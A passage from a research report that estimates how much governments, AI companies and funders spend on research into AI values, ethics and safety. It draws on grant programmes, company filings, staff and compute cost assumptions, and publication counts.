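The European 30.3 per cent is not directly comparable with NSF's 10 to 15 per cent. Eticas counted every call that mentioned the subject even once, regardless of the call's value. The Federation of American Scientists estimated shares of money and classified each project by its main aim. A call for hospital software that asks applicants to respect patients' privacy would count in the Eticas study but not in the Federation's.

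Eticas also found that ethics tended to be a separate area of study instead of a part of every call. It criticized this separation because engineers could leave ethics to someone else. But the separation helps in counting the money, since a project devoted to ethics is much easier to find and price than a few paragraphs in an engineering proposal. Eticas has published its dataset, so a researcher could pick out those projects and sort them.

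### American programmes by name

NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* programme covers much more than AI, though it looks at first like the best American candidate. It paid teams to build ethical, legal and social considerations into new technology, and awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams in its first round. AI was one of three priority areas, alongside biotechnology and disaster prevention, and one of the projects is on alternative ways of dealing with human waste.

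There are fewer projects than teams. Of the 14 larger awards, four went to partners in a single project on privacy in AI training data, and five went to two other projects, so the 14 awards cover eight projects in total. Eight projects at the maximum of $1.5 million, 21 planning grants at $300,000 and nine workshops at $75,000 come to $19.0 million, which fits the announcement. Fourteen separate projects could have cost $21 million before counting the planning grants and workshops.

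Twenty-four of the 44 titles, covering 20 projects, mention AI. At the maximum grant amounts, these projects cost $8.5 million in total. The first year accounts for $3.7 million of that if the planning grants last two years and the larger grants last three. Seven of the projects seem mainly to build or apply a tool, such as a system for training emergency dispatchers. Without those seven, the first-year total is $1.9 million.

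Nearly all of this belongs in the broad count. A workshop costing at most $75,000, on how science museums could help the public take part in shaping AI, comes closest to narrow work. The privacy project is also participatory, but it concerns the data developers may use, not how a model should behave.

The other programme, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is easier to classify because it funds technical safety research, which falls outside all three counts. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, on topics such as stress-testing self-driving software and keeping power systems safe in unusual conditions. Only one of the 11 descriptions mentions human values. Researchers at two universities will write algorithms to check whether an AI program obeys safety constraints, and the description lists alignment with human values among the expected benefits. A search for "human values" would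 therefore have added about $1 million of engineering to a count of values research.

Open Philanthropy's contribution to this programme also appears in its own records. Money from ReDDDoT's foundation partners, which included Ford and Patrick J. McGovern, could also appear twice.

### Britain and Canada

The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. More than 800 teams applied, and the institute shortlisted 101 before choosing 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million, so at most £21.4 million is public money. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety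 Tactical Opportunities Fund also contribute, and both appear in Manifund's list of safety funders.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the money has been awarded. The February announcement described the £27 million as available, but the UK AI Security Institute says on the fund's website that more than £27 million was awarded in the first round. If the website is right, the average project received about £450,000, and the second round will need new money.

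The institute defines alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, so most of the fund goes to technical safety research. Two of the three projects the institute describes fit this definition closely. One is a design for an AI system with little agency of its own, and the other is a method for making training more predictable. In the third, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study the rules and institutions around AI systems that people are already using. This work belongs at least partly in the broad count. If a tenth of the fund went to such work over two years, that would be £1.35 million a year.

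Canada's share is small. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that the Canadian research organisation CIFAR supports as part of the Alignment Project. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, making C$660,000 in total for the four. The funding reaches the headline's $1M only if CIFAR extends at least some of the projects for a second year. The projects are about statistics, physics and game theory, although a Canadian minister welcomed the awards as helping to keep AI "aligned with our values". One studies how to keep control when several AI agents work together, so it could fit the middle count.

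In March 2026 CIFAR announced a separate award of more than C$1 million for "sociotechnical challenges in AI safety". That label suggests that the award belongs in the broad count.

Britain also has a smaller programme that is easier to classify. The UK AI Security Institute made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other vital systems come to depend on AI, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). This is societal research, so it belongs in the broad count.

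The table shows each programme's funding in millions of US dollars per year, at assumed exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $0.70 to the Canadian dollar. The yearly figures are based on assumed grant lengths of two or three years for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, two years for the Alignment Project, and one or two years for the systemic safety grants.

| Programme | Yearly flow | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
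|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDDDoT, AI projects in the first year | 3.7 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 3.6 to 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment Project, including Canada | 17.6 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Systemic AI safety grants | 2.6 to 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| **Total** | **28 to 32** | **0 to 0.1** | **0 to 0.2** | **4.5 to 10.7** |

CIFAR's sociotechnical award would add at most $0.7 million to the broad total. A larger omission is UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils. It helps pay for the Alignment Project but also runs its own programmes on responsible AI, so the British part of the total is too low.

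The programmes don't all fall in the same year either. The Alignment Project announced its first grants in February 2026, so it adds nothing to spending in 2025.

The narrow total is at most $100,000, which is less than a university spends on one philosopher in a year. Governments may fund more narrow work than this total includes, because a philosophy or law department can use an ordinary research grant, or salaries that a public university pays anyway, to study who should decide how AI behaves. Neither kind of funding would appear under any of these names.

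### What remains at NSF

NSF has archived the web pages of both ReDDDoT and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so neither is open to new applicants. Archiving a call does not cancel existing grants, and the larger ReDDDoT projects could run for three years. HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025), an entry on a site that tracks public funding, lists a second ReDDDoT call in April 2025 for about 31 grants worth $12 million. It is unclear whether NSF made those awards.

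Funding for AI itself has held up better. NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, with support from Capital One and Intel. The institutes will work on subjects such as mental health, new materials, drug development and human-AI collaboration. The research on collaboration might include some work on values, but that is not its stated purpose.

New safety money from NSF is for national security research. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, introduced AI Forge, a programme of university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a procurement listing, lists funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. Four projects at $3 million each would cost more than the whole $10.9 million round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AI Forge funds only technical safety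 research, so it does not replace ReDDDoT.

Reports of drastic cuts at NSF often describe budget requests that Congress then rejected. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in the 2026 fiscal year, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, a summary by the engineering society ASME. The 2027 request is almost as low, at $3.96 billion. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) describes that as a cut of nearly 55 per cent and lists AI among the priorities, though its funding would still fall.

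For values research, the details of the 2027 request matter more than the total. The request would close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, an obvious place for research on what people want from AI. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that it would also cut the technology directorate, which ran ReDDDoT, by 43 per cent. By contrast, the 2026 request would have cut NSF's core AI funding by 25 per cent, from $549 million to $412 million, while cutting the agency's total budget by more than half. Even if Congress again rejects the totals, the requests show which research the administration would protect.

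### National totals

Public spending on values research looks small next to total public spending on AI, but how small depends on which total is used. Official and academic totals differ widely. Agencies' reports to NITRD add up to $2.24 billion for core AI research in 2024 and an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI searched award records instead and found $5.86 billion for 2024.

Figures for NSF's AI spending in 2024 vary widely by source. The computing directorate planned $342 million, NITRD reports $550 million for the whole agency, and NSF's share of the grants that Stanford HAI counted comes to about $1.9 billion. If 1 per cent of NSF's AI money went to values research, that would be $3.4 million, $5.5 million or $19 million, depending on the figure used. Multiplying a share from one study by a total from another can therefore easily give a result that is wrong by a factor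 of five.

Part of the difference comes from projects that involve AI but are not mainly about it. NITRD lists these in a separate table, and agencies estimate how much of a robotics or data programme counts as AI research. Including them raises the 2026 request for AI from $1.83 billion to $2.8 billion. Nobody asks agencies to estimate how much of an AI programme concerns values, though they could use the same method.

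An older NITRD series gives $3.12 billion for 2023, also including the partly relevant projects. NITRD describes that series as non-defence spending, while the newer tables include the Pentagon, so the lower figures in the newer tables don't show that spending fell.

European figures are even harder to use. Stanford HAI reports about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts in European countries from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Many of these amounts are the maximum a government may spend over several years. The figures also leave out grants because European grant records are too incomplete. In the United States, grants made up 86 per cent of the 2024 total. A European total without grants omits most of the research, and probably nearly all the research on values.

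There is no comparable figure for China. Chinese agencies almost certainly fund some research into AI's values, and a worldwide total should treat the amount as unknown, not as zero. The Chinese government invests heavily in AI generally. Stanford HAI counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China, against 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. China's premier also announced a plan for the global governance of AI in July 2025, but neither the plan nor the supercomputer count shows how much is spent on research into AI's values. Spending by most other governments is also unknown. Australia's AI safety institute, for example, has joined the Alignment Project, but the institute in London did not publish a separate amount for it.

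### Military contracts

The largest figures for public AI spending are the least suitable for comparison, because they consist almost entirely of military contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent.

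Potential value is what the government could spend if it used every option in a contract. The amount it had obligated, meaning legally committed to pay, was $7.2 billion, or about a thirteenth of the potential value. Much of the potential value is in contracts that set a price separately for each order, so the government may never spend it. Between the previous batch of contracts and this one, potential value rose twentyfold, while obligations rose about elevenfold.

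These contracts are also mostly purchases. A contract for software that helps analysts read satellite images is public spending on AI, but it doesn't fund research the way a university grant does. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, the Defense Department accounts for 74 per cent of the money in contracts and similar agreements but only 2 per cent of the money in grants. Military spending therefore distorts a total that includes purchases far more than a total of research grants alone.

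If governments spent $10 million a year on work in the broad count, that would be 0.03 per cent of the contracts' potential value, which is about $37 billion a year over the two and a half years they cover. It would be 0.35 per cent of the obligations, which are $2.9 billion a year, and 0.64 per cent of NITRD's core AI research for 2024, which is $1.56 billion without the Pentagon's share. The last comparison is the fairest because it compares research with other civilian research.

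## Company accounts, staff and computing power

The people with the most direct say over a model's values work for the company that makes it, and their cost doesn't appear in any grant list or award database. Company accounts give fairly reliable totals, but only for much broader categories of spending. Working out the share spent on values research requires rough estimates of how many people do the work, what each costs and how much computing power they use.

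### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's share-offering filing gives the most reliable figures, because American law makes a company liable for false statements in one. Auditors check the filing's full-year accounts, but usually not its half-year ones.

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart published with Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). Merck, Pfizer and the five other drug companies on the chart all spent less. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the same six months were $8.945 billion, and its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

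Research uses much of the computing power, so adding the two expenses would count that part twice. Even if Anthropic had used all its computing power for research, the difference between the two expenses, about $0.8 billion, must have been spent on other research costs, presumably mostly pay.

Neither figure separates safety or values work from the rest, and accounting rules don't require companies to report it separately. One percent of the six-month research expense is $97 million, so a guess at the share spent on values work could easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars.

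Costs are also rising too fast to use one period's spending as an estimate for the next. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing power in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to the investment research site Sacra. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You of the research group Epoch AI, puts that rate at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

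Some of the increase came from higher prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17 billion, but Anthropic went from a profit to an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the $567 million loss to $5 billion of short-term computing power, which Sacra describes as more expensive. A safety team that used the same number of chips in both quarters could therefore have cost more in the third.

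Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing. Spending that much at the third quarter's rate would take nearly 23 years.

By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing power is tripling each year, while Anthropic's is quadrupling. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Converting that share into dollars would require a price for each type of chip and contract.

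Deciding how much computing power to attribute to an AI company is hard. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives two examples. Google DeepMind's researchers also support Google's ordinary business, to an extent outsiders can't see. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers and share the revenue, so one could attribute those chips to either the cloud company or the AI developer.

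### Work that serves two purposes

Better accounts would not fully show how much companies spend on research into AI values, because much of the relevant spending is a joint cost, meaning that it serves more than one purpose. Anthropic says in the filing that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. A single project can serve all three.

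Training the assistant not to invent anything about the law protects the woman who consulted it about her promise to her father. It also makes the product easier to sell, since law firms and hospitals will not pay for an assistant that makes things up. Similarly, a constitution sets out values but also gives the assistant a steady personality that customers may like.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on its assistant's honesty, and would have spent $7 million of that for commercial reasons alone. The stand-alone cost is $10 million, which is what the work would cost if honesty were its only purpose. The incremental cost is $3 million, which is what the company would save if it did only the work it had commercial reasons to do.

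A donor judging whether the subject is neglected needs the $10 million figure, because the work gets done whatever the company's motive. The $3 million figure measures how much profit the company gives up for the public good. The counts in this report measure how much work is paid for, so they use the stand-alone cost.

Outsiders can rarely calculate the incremental cost. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety, because the company wants to look normal to investors. A company addressing regulators or the public would have a motive to overstate that sacrifice, and might describe commercial work as safety work.

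Computing power raises the same problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, serving customers and internal use. The company can move a chip from a safety experiment to a paying customer overnight. Gan, an economist, also notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than training is from customer use, partly because good safety research can make a model more capable.

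### What one researcher costs

The usual way round these problems is to count people:

yearly cost = team size × salary × overhead multiplier

The multiplier covers the costs of employing a researcher beyond salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30 per cent to a salary, and offices, travel and computing power add more. The 2024 table of AI safety grants uses this method for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company called Conjecture.

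To estimate total costs from wages, the compiler looked at the tax returns of two safety non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. He used 2 as a rule of thumb and estimated that the four companies' safety teams cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. With that multiplier and an average salary of $200,000, for example, $32 million would pay for 80 researchers.

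He thought the estimate was probably too low, because companies use far more computing power than non-profits do. It is now much too low, because pay has risen and researchers have begun to use AI systems heavily in their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That is about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days, which is more than many researchers' salaries. Buntz quotes an executive at the chip maker Nvidia as saying that his deep learning team's computing costs were "far beyond" its employee costs.

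List prices overstate what a company pays for its own AI. Gan finds from one leading company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The company appears to be Anthropic, whose filing the paper quotes. If so, and if the share holds for the first half of the year, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on computing power to serve customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Supplying AI that sells for $1 then took at most about 15 cents of computing power, and supplying $550,000 worth took at most about $80,000.

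Using the list price can still be justified, because Anthropic says that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. When chips are scarce, a researcher who uses one takes it from a customer who would have paid full price. The accounting cost would be $80,000, but the revenue the company gave up might be closer to $550,000.

A philosopher who drafts principles probably uses less AI than the median researcher at OpenAI, who may have several programs running experiments all day. The estimates below therefore use these assumptions for one person's full cost in 2026:

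| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, including shares | $300,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
| Overhead multiplier | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| AI use | $20,000 | $140,000 | $550,000 |
| **Full cost** | **$410,000** | **$860,000** | **$1,750,000** |

The pay figures are guesses based on the several hundred thousand dollars that leading AI companies commonly advertise for research jobs. The multipliers are the compiler's figure for taxes and benefits alone, his figure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his rule of thumb. Redwood's multiplier of 3.3 would be a poor choice because it already includes a lot of computing power, and the table adds AI use separately. The central case assumes a quarter of the AI use of OpenAI's median researcher, at list prices. The low case assumes the same use at 15% of list prices, and the high case assumes that researcher's full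 use at list prices.

Pay is especially hard to measure when it includes shares. A company normally records a grant of shares at its value on the day of the grant. Someone who joined Anthropic early may hold shares worth many times the recorded expense, after a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. The recorded expense correctly measures what Anthropic gave up at the time, but it is a poor guide to what another employer would have to offer that person today.

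With the central values for pay and the multiplier, and the full $550,000 of AI at list prices, one technical researcher costs $1.27 million a year. The same 80 researchers would cost about $102 million a year, more than three times the old estimate.

### How many people work on values

No company publishes the number of people who decide how its models should behave, but journalists have reported the sizes of two relevant teams. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's model behaviour team, which shaped ChatGPT's personality, had about 14 researchers. In December 2025, The Verge reported that nine people worked on Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how people use Claude and how it affects them.

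Counting staff by team name is unreliable. OpenAI was merging its 14-person model behaviour team into a much larger group that does post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. A count by team name would have left out those 14 people, although most of them presumably kept doing similar work. It would also leave out the lawyers, policy staff and executives who take part in decisions about a model's values but don't belong to any such team.

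The estimate below divides the work into three parts, one for each of the three counts. All the numbers are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a constitution count as one. The low case covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, the central case four companies and the high case five.

| Work | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing constitutions and specifications, and deciding whose views they should reflect | 6 | 16 | 40 |
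| Shaping a model's character, gathering public views, testing a model's values, studying AI welfare | 7 | 40 | 100 |
| Studying effects on society | 18 | 80 | 200 |

We assume that three, four or eight people at each company work on writing. That is few for a document that millions of conversations depend on, but a text doesn't need many authors, and most people who comment on drafts do so alongside another job.

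The estimate for character work starts from OpenAI's team of 14 people. The three cases assume teams of 14, 20 and 30 at each company, with a quarter, a half and two-thirds of the team's time going to questions that belong in the middle count and the rest to engineering. For example, a researcher who works out whether users in different countries want the assistant to volunteer an opinion on the daughter's promise is doing elicitation of values, but if she then spends a month getting the model to do it reliably, that month counts as technical work.

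For research on AI's effects on society, the low case uses nine people per company, the size of Anthropic's team. The higher cases use 20 and 40, to allow for growth since 2025 and for economists and others who work elsewhere in the company.

Multiplying by the full cost of a person gives the following cumulative totals for a year.

| Count | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $2.5 million | $14 million | $70 million |
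| Middle | $5.3 million | $48 million | $245 million |
| Broad | $13 million | $117 million | $595 million |

The high figures combine the largest team sizes with the highest cost per person. These are unlikely to both be right, because teams that large would probably include many junior people, who cost less.

Even so, companies may well be the largest funders of narrow work. The central estimate of their spending is $14 million, more than the $10 million that all the AI safety funders together could have spent on such work in 2025 under the most generous assumptions. The companies' total is high mostly because their staff are expensive. Sixteen of them cost as much as about 90 university philosophers at $150,000 each. By headcount, the companies would look far less dominant.

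These sums are still too small to show up in the accounts. Four writers at Anthropic would cost $3.4 million a year on the central assumptions, or $1.7 million in six months. The published research figure for the first half of 2026, $9.74 billion, is rounded to the nearest $10 million, so Anthropic could double the number of people writing its constitution without changing that figure.

The estimate leaves out pay for the people who rank a model's answers, because instruction training falls outside all three counts. It also leaves out the cost of training the finished model, because a company would train the model whatever values it chose, although those values are in some sense the product of the whole training process. The estimate does not cover Chinese companies.

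### Computing power for safety

Staff costs no longer make up most of what a company spends on safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power. Its other two measures are how much AI research AI systems carry out and how well people oversee AI agents.

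EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for 13 to 20 July. Safety work used an estimated 6 per cent of the company's AI research computing power, and research led by AI systems used about 12 per cent. Adding the two shares could count some work twice, because AI systems can do safety research too.

The 6 per cent is a share of Anthropic's research computing power, and nobody outside the company knows exactly how large that total is. If research took 55 to 73 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the third quarter, safety's share was $325 million to $430 million. Over a year that would be $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

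This large figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from a single week to a whole year, relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, and assumes that safety teams used chips of average cost. But even if the true amount were a quarter of this, one company's safety computing would cost ten times the older staff-based estimate for the entire safety teams of four companies.

Almost all of this spending is on technical research and falls outside the three counts. Assuming that 1 per cent of it went on values would add $13 million to $17 million a year to the middle count, about as much as the central estimate for everyone who writes constitutions.

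The cost of a typical study suggests that 1 per cent is too much. Suppose researchers ask a model 100,000 questions to find out which values it shows, with 200 tokens (pieces of words) in each question and about 1,000 in each answer. Buntz gives the price of Claude Mythos, an expensive model, as $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At those prices, the questions would cost $500 and the answers $12,500. An annual budget of $13 million would pay for a thousand such studies at list prices.

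Values research is expensive only when it involves training. To compare five draft constitutions properly, a team would have to train a version of the model on each and then test all five. Companies surely do some of this. An outside philosopher with a grant can't afford to do it with the largest models, which may be one reason so much of the work on constitutions happens inside the companies.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

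Before Anthropic published its estimate, the best-known figure for safety computing came from a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023. OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A new Superalignment team was to use it.

The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Suppose it had 100 units then and set 20 aside. If its total capacity tripled every year, as You estimates its spending has, those 20 units would be 6.7 per cent of the total after one year, 2.2 per cent after two, 0.7 per cent after three and about 0.25 per cent at the end of the four years. OpenAI could have kept its promise while using almost all its new computing power for other work.

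OpenAI does not seem to have kept this promise even for the first year. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune magazine reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20 per cent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

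A 2023 estimate of safety spending that counted 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing costs, based on the company's pledge to its Superalignment team, would have been badly wrong. The error would have been worse for an estimate of values research, because the team worked on the technical question of how people could control systems more capable than themselves. The pledge would have added nothing to any of the three counts even if OpenAI had met it in full.

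### Gan's 5 per cent

Gan's paper models a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Gan took these numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are a starting point for calculations, and no company reported them.

Gan's 5 per cent also has a different base from Anthropic's 6 per cent, which is a share of research computing power. Gan's figure is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. As a share of research computing power alone, it is 5 ÷ 55, or 9.1 per cent, about one and a half times Anthropic's estimate. If research takes 55 to 73 per cent of all computing power, Anthropic's 6 per cent is 3.3 to 4.4 per cent of the total.

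What the model can show is the cost of raising safety's share. The extra computing power has to come either from customers or from capability research, and the speed of capability research depends on its share in this way:

speed = productivity of current models × √(research share × total computing power)

Doubling the safety share of computing power from 5 to 10 per cent by taking five points from research would cut research's share from 50 to 45 per cent. Research would have a tenth less computing power but would slow by only about 5 per cent, because its speed varies with the square root of its computing power. Taking the five points from customers instead would cut their share from 45 to 40 per cent, a reduction of 11 per cent. With total spending of $40 billion a year, the five points are worth $2 billion in either case.

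The formula leaves out the harm that slower research does to customers. In the model, a company that finishes its capability research can give those chips to customers, so each month of delay makes them wait another month for a large improvement in service. With Gan's starting shares and full use of the freed chips, taking chips from customers for extra safety work therefore does less harm than taking them from capability research.

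The answer reverses once research takes more than about 64 per cent of computing power, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan argues that that company is past this point, since its accounts show 73 per cent of computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. But Gan counts all of that 73 per cent as research. Some of it goes to free users and the company's own internal work, which could bring the research share below 64 per cent.

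The paper also estimates how much extra safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If racing ahead carried a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, spending more on safety early would lower it to 51 per cent. A 25 per cent chance would fall to 14 per cent. In exchange, customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month period. Gan presents these figures as the results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so their accuracy depends on those judgements, above all the starting probability.

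Gan's model assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of computing power that safety gets, not the amount. This matters for anyone who uses spending to measure effort, because if a company's costs quadruple while the safety share stays at 5 per cent, spending on safety quadruples but safety knowledge grows no faster than before. The assumption may be too strong, since a fixed experiment gets easier to run as chips become plentiful. But it fits cases where each new model is bigger than the last and researchers have to study it afresh.

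Some experts have proposed much larger shares. According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third would have been $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. "Ethical use" could include values research, but a company could also meet the target with technical safety work alone.

### Grants to outsiders

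Companies also pay outside researchers, and these payments are much easier to find because the companies announce them. The main ones that bear on values or society are:

| Grant | Total | Smallest count it belongs in | Counted in an earlier section |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, democratic inputs to AI | $1 million | Narrow | No |
| OpenAI, research on AI morality | $1 million | Middle, perhaps narrow | Yes |
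| OpenAI, share of the Alignment Project | £5.6 million | None, mostly | Yes |
| Anthropic, economic research fund | $200 million | Broad | No |

OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs is clearly narrow work. In 2023 its non-profit arm offered ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide what rules AI systems should follow. Some teams built software for collecting and combining opinions, which on its own would belong in the middle count. The grants funded short experiments, so they add nothing to a figure for 2025 or 2026.

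The morality grant went to Duke University and ended in 2025. The contribution to the Alignment Project, the fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is about $3.6 million a year for two years, nearly all of it for technical research.

Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic committed an "initial" $200 million in June 2026 to study AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. That is a hundred times the size of OpenAI's two grants on values combined. Anthropic's *Economic Research* says the money will support outside research on the policies the company has proposed and on other open questions. If Anthropic spends it over three to five years, it will add $40 million to $67 million a year to the broad count. The narrow count excludes it because research on how to help displaced workers doesn't address how a model should behave.

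Not all of that money will pay for research in the ordinary sense. The fund will back trials of public policies, and carrying out a policy can cost more than studying it. If a trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for a year, the payments would total $12 million, while the researchers might cost $2 million. A strict count would include only the $2 million. None of the counts should include the separate $150 million that Anthropic promised for fellowships, which Euronews describes as helping people early in their careers to spread AI's benefits.

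Credits for using a company's own models can also make spending figures misleading. Anthropic offered them alongside cash grants in the smaller economic programme it began in 2025. When it released Mythos to a group of organisations working on software security, it promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations, according to Buntz. If supplying a dollar's worth of AI takes 15 cents of computing power, $100 million in credits costs the company about $15 million. Researchers who receive the credits may value them at anything up to the full price, depending on what they would otherwise have bought.

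Some critics object to companies funding this research at all. Fortune (2026) quotes DeVaan, who has studied the giving of the very rich, as saying that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". She wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms, and thinks the public should decide what a company's charitable duties are. A larger fund would not answer her objection, which is about who controls the money. The objection is stronger for research on values than for research on jobs, because an economist can check a company-funded study of wages against public statistics, while there are none for checking whether the company chose the right values.

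The largest charitable item in Anthropic's accounts, matching donations, is separate from these programmes. Sacra reports about $2 billion of charges for it in the third quarter of 2026, more than AI safety funders expect to give in the whole year. The company treats these gifts as non-cash contributions, and employees have a large say in which charities benefit. Some of the money could go to AI safety or even to research on values, but it will be as hard to trace as the founders' pledge.

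## Publications, researcher numbers and disclosed funding

Papers and researchers are easier to count than money, because researchers put their names on what they publish and employers list their staff online. Both counts help judge whether the spending estimates from grants, budgets and accounts are plausible, though neither gives a spending figure directly.

### Counts of safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has the largest count of publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 per cent of all AI research. In newer ETO figures, American organisations account for 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

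To select the articles, ETO labelled a sample by hand, then looked for simple rules, such as keywords, that predicted those labels. It used the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time to train a classifier, which it ran on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO says the classifier sometimes flags the wrong articles.

The definition of safety is a bigger problem for a count of values research, because ETO excludes normative arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. In its example, an article arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics probably doesn't count, but one on making a system stick to utilitarian values probably does. That rule would exclude a paper on whether an assistant should tell the daughter to keep her promise, but include one on getting the assistant to give the chosen answer every time. The 45,000 articles must therefore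 contain very little narrow work.

Stanford HAI uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, up from 1,278 the year before. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). Some papers fall under more than one topic, and there is no separate topic for the values AI should hold.

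The keywords also seem to miss many relevant papers. Two of the six conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), exist for this kind of research, yet only 67 per cent of FAccT papers and 55 per cent of AIES papers matched. The papers that did not match could easily include one on who should decide how a chatbot behaves.

### Telling ethics papers from safety papers

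In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to filter 102,329 works at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years, and gives the most detailed breakdown of topics. It counted 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers grew much faster, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered the 1,213 ethics papers for the first time. The study's main purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the safety papers named Black communities.

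Roytburg and Miller find about as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro find half as many. Most of the gap comes from their different definitions of safety. Silva and Oduro compared the labels for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies and agreed with 81 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27 per cent of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller count work on the reliability of ordinary AI systems, such as image classifiers, as safety research, whereas Silva and Oduro count only research on the risks of highly capable systems.

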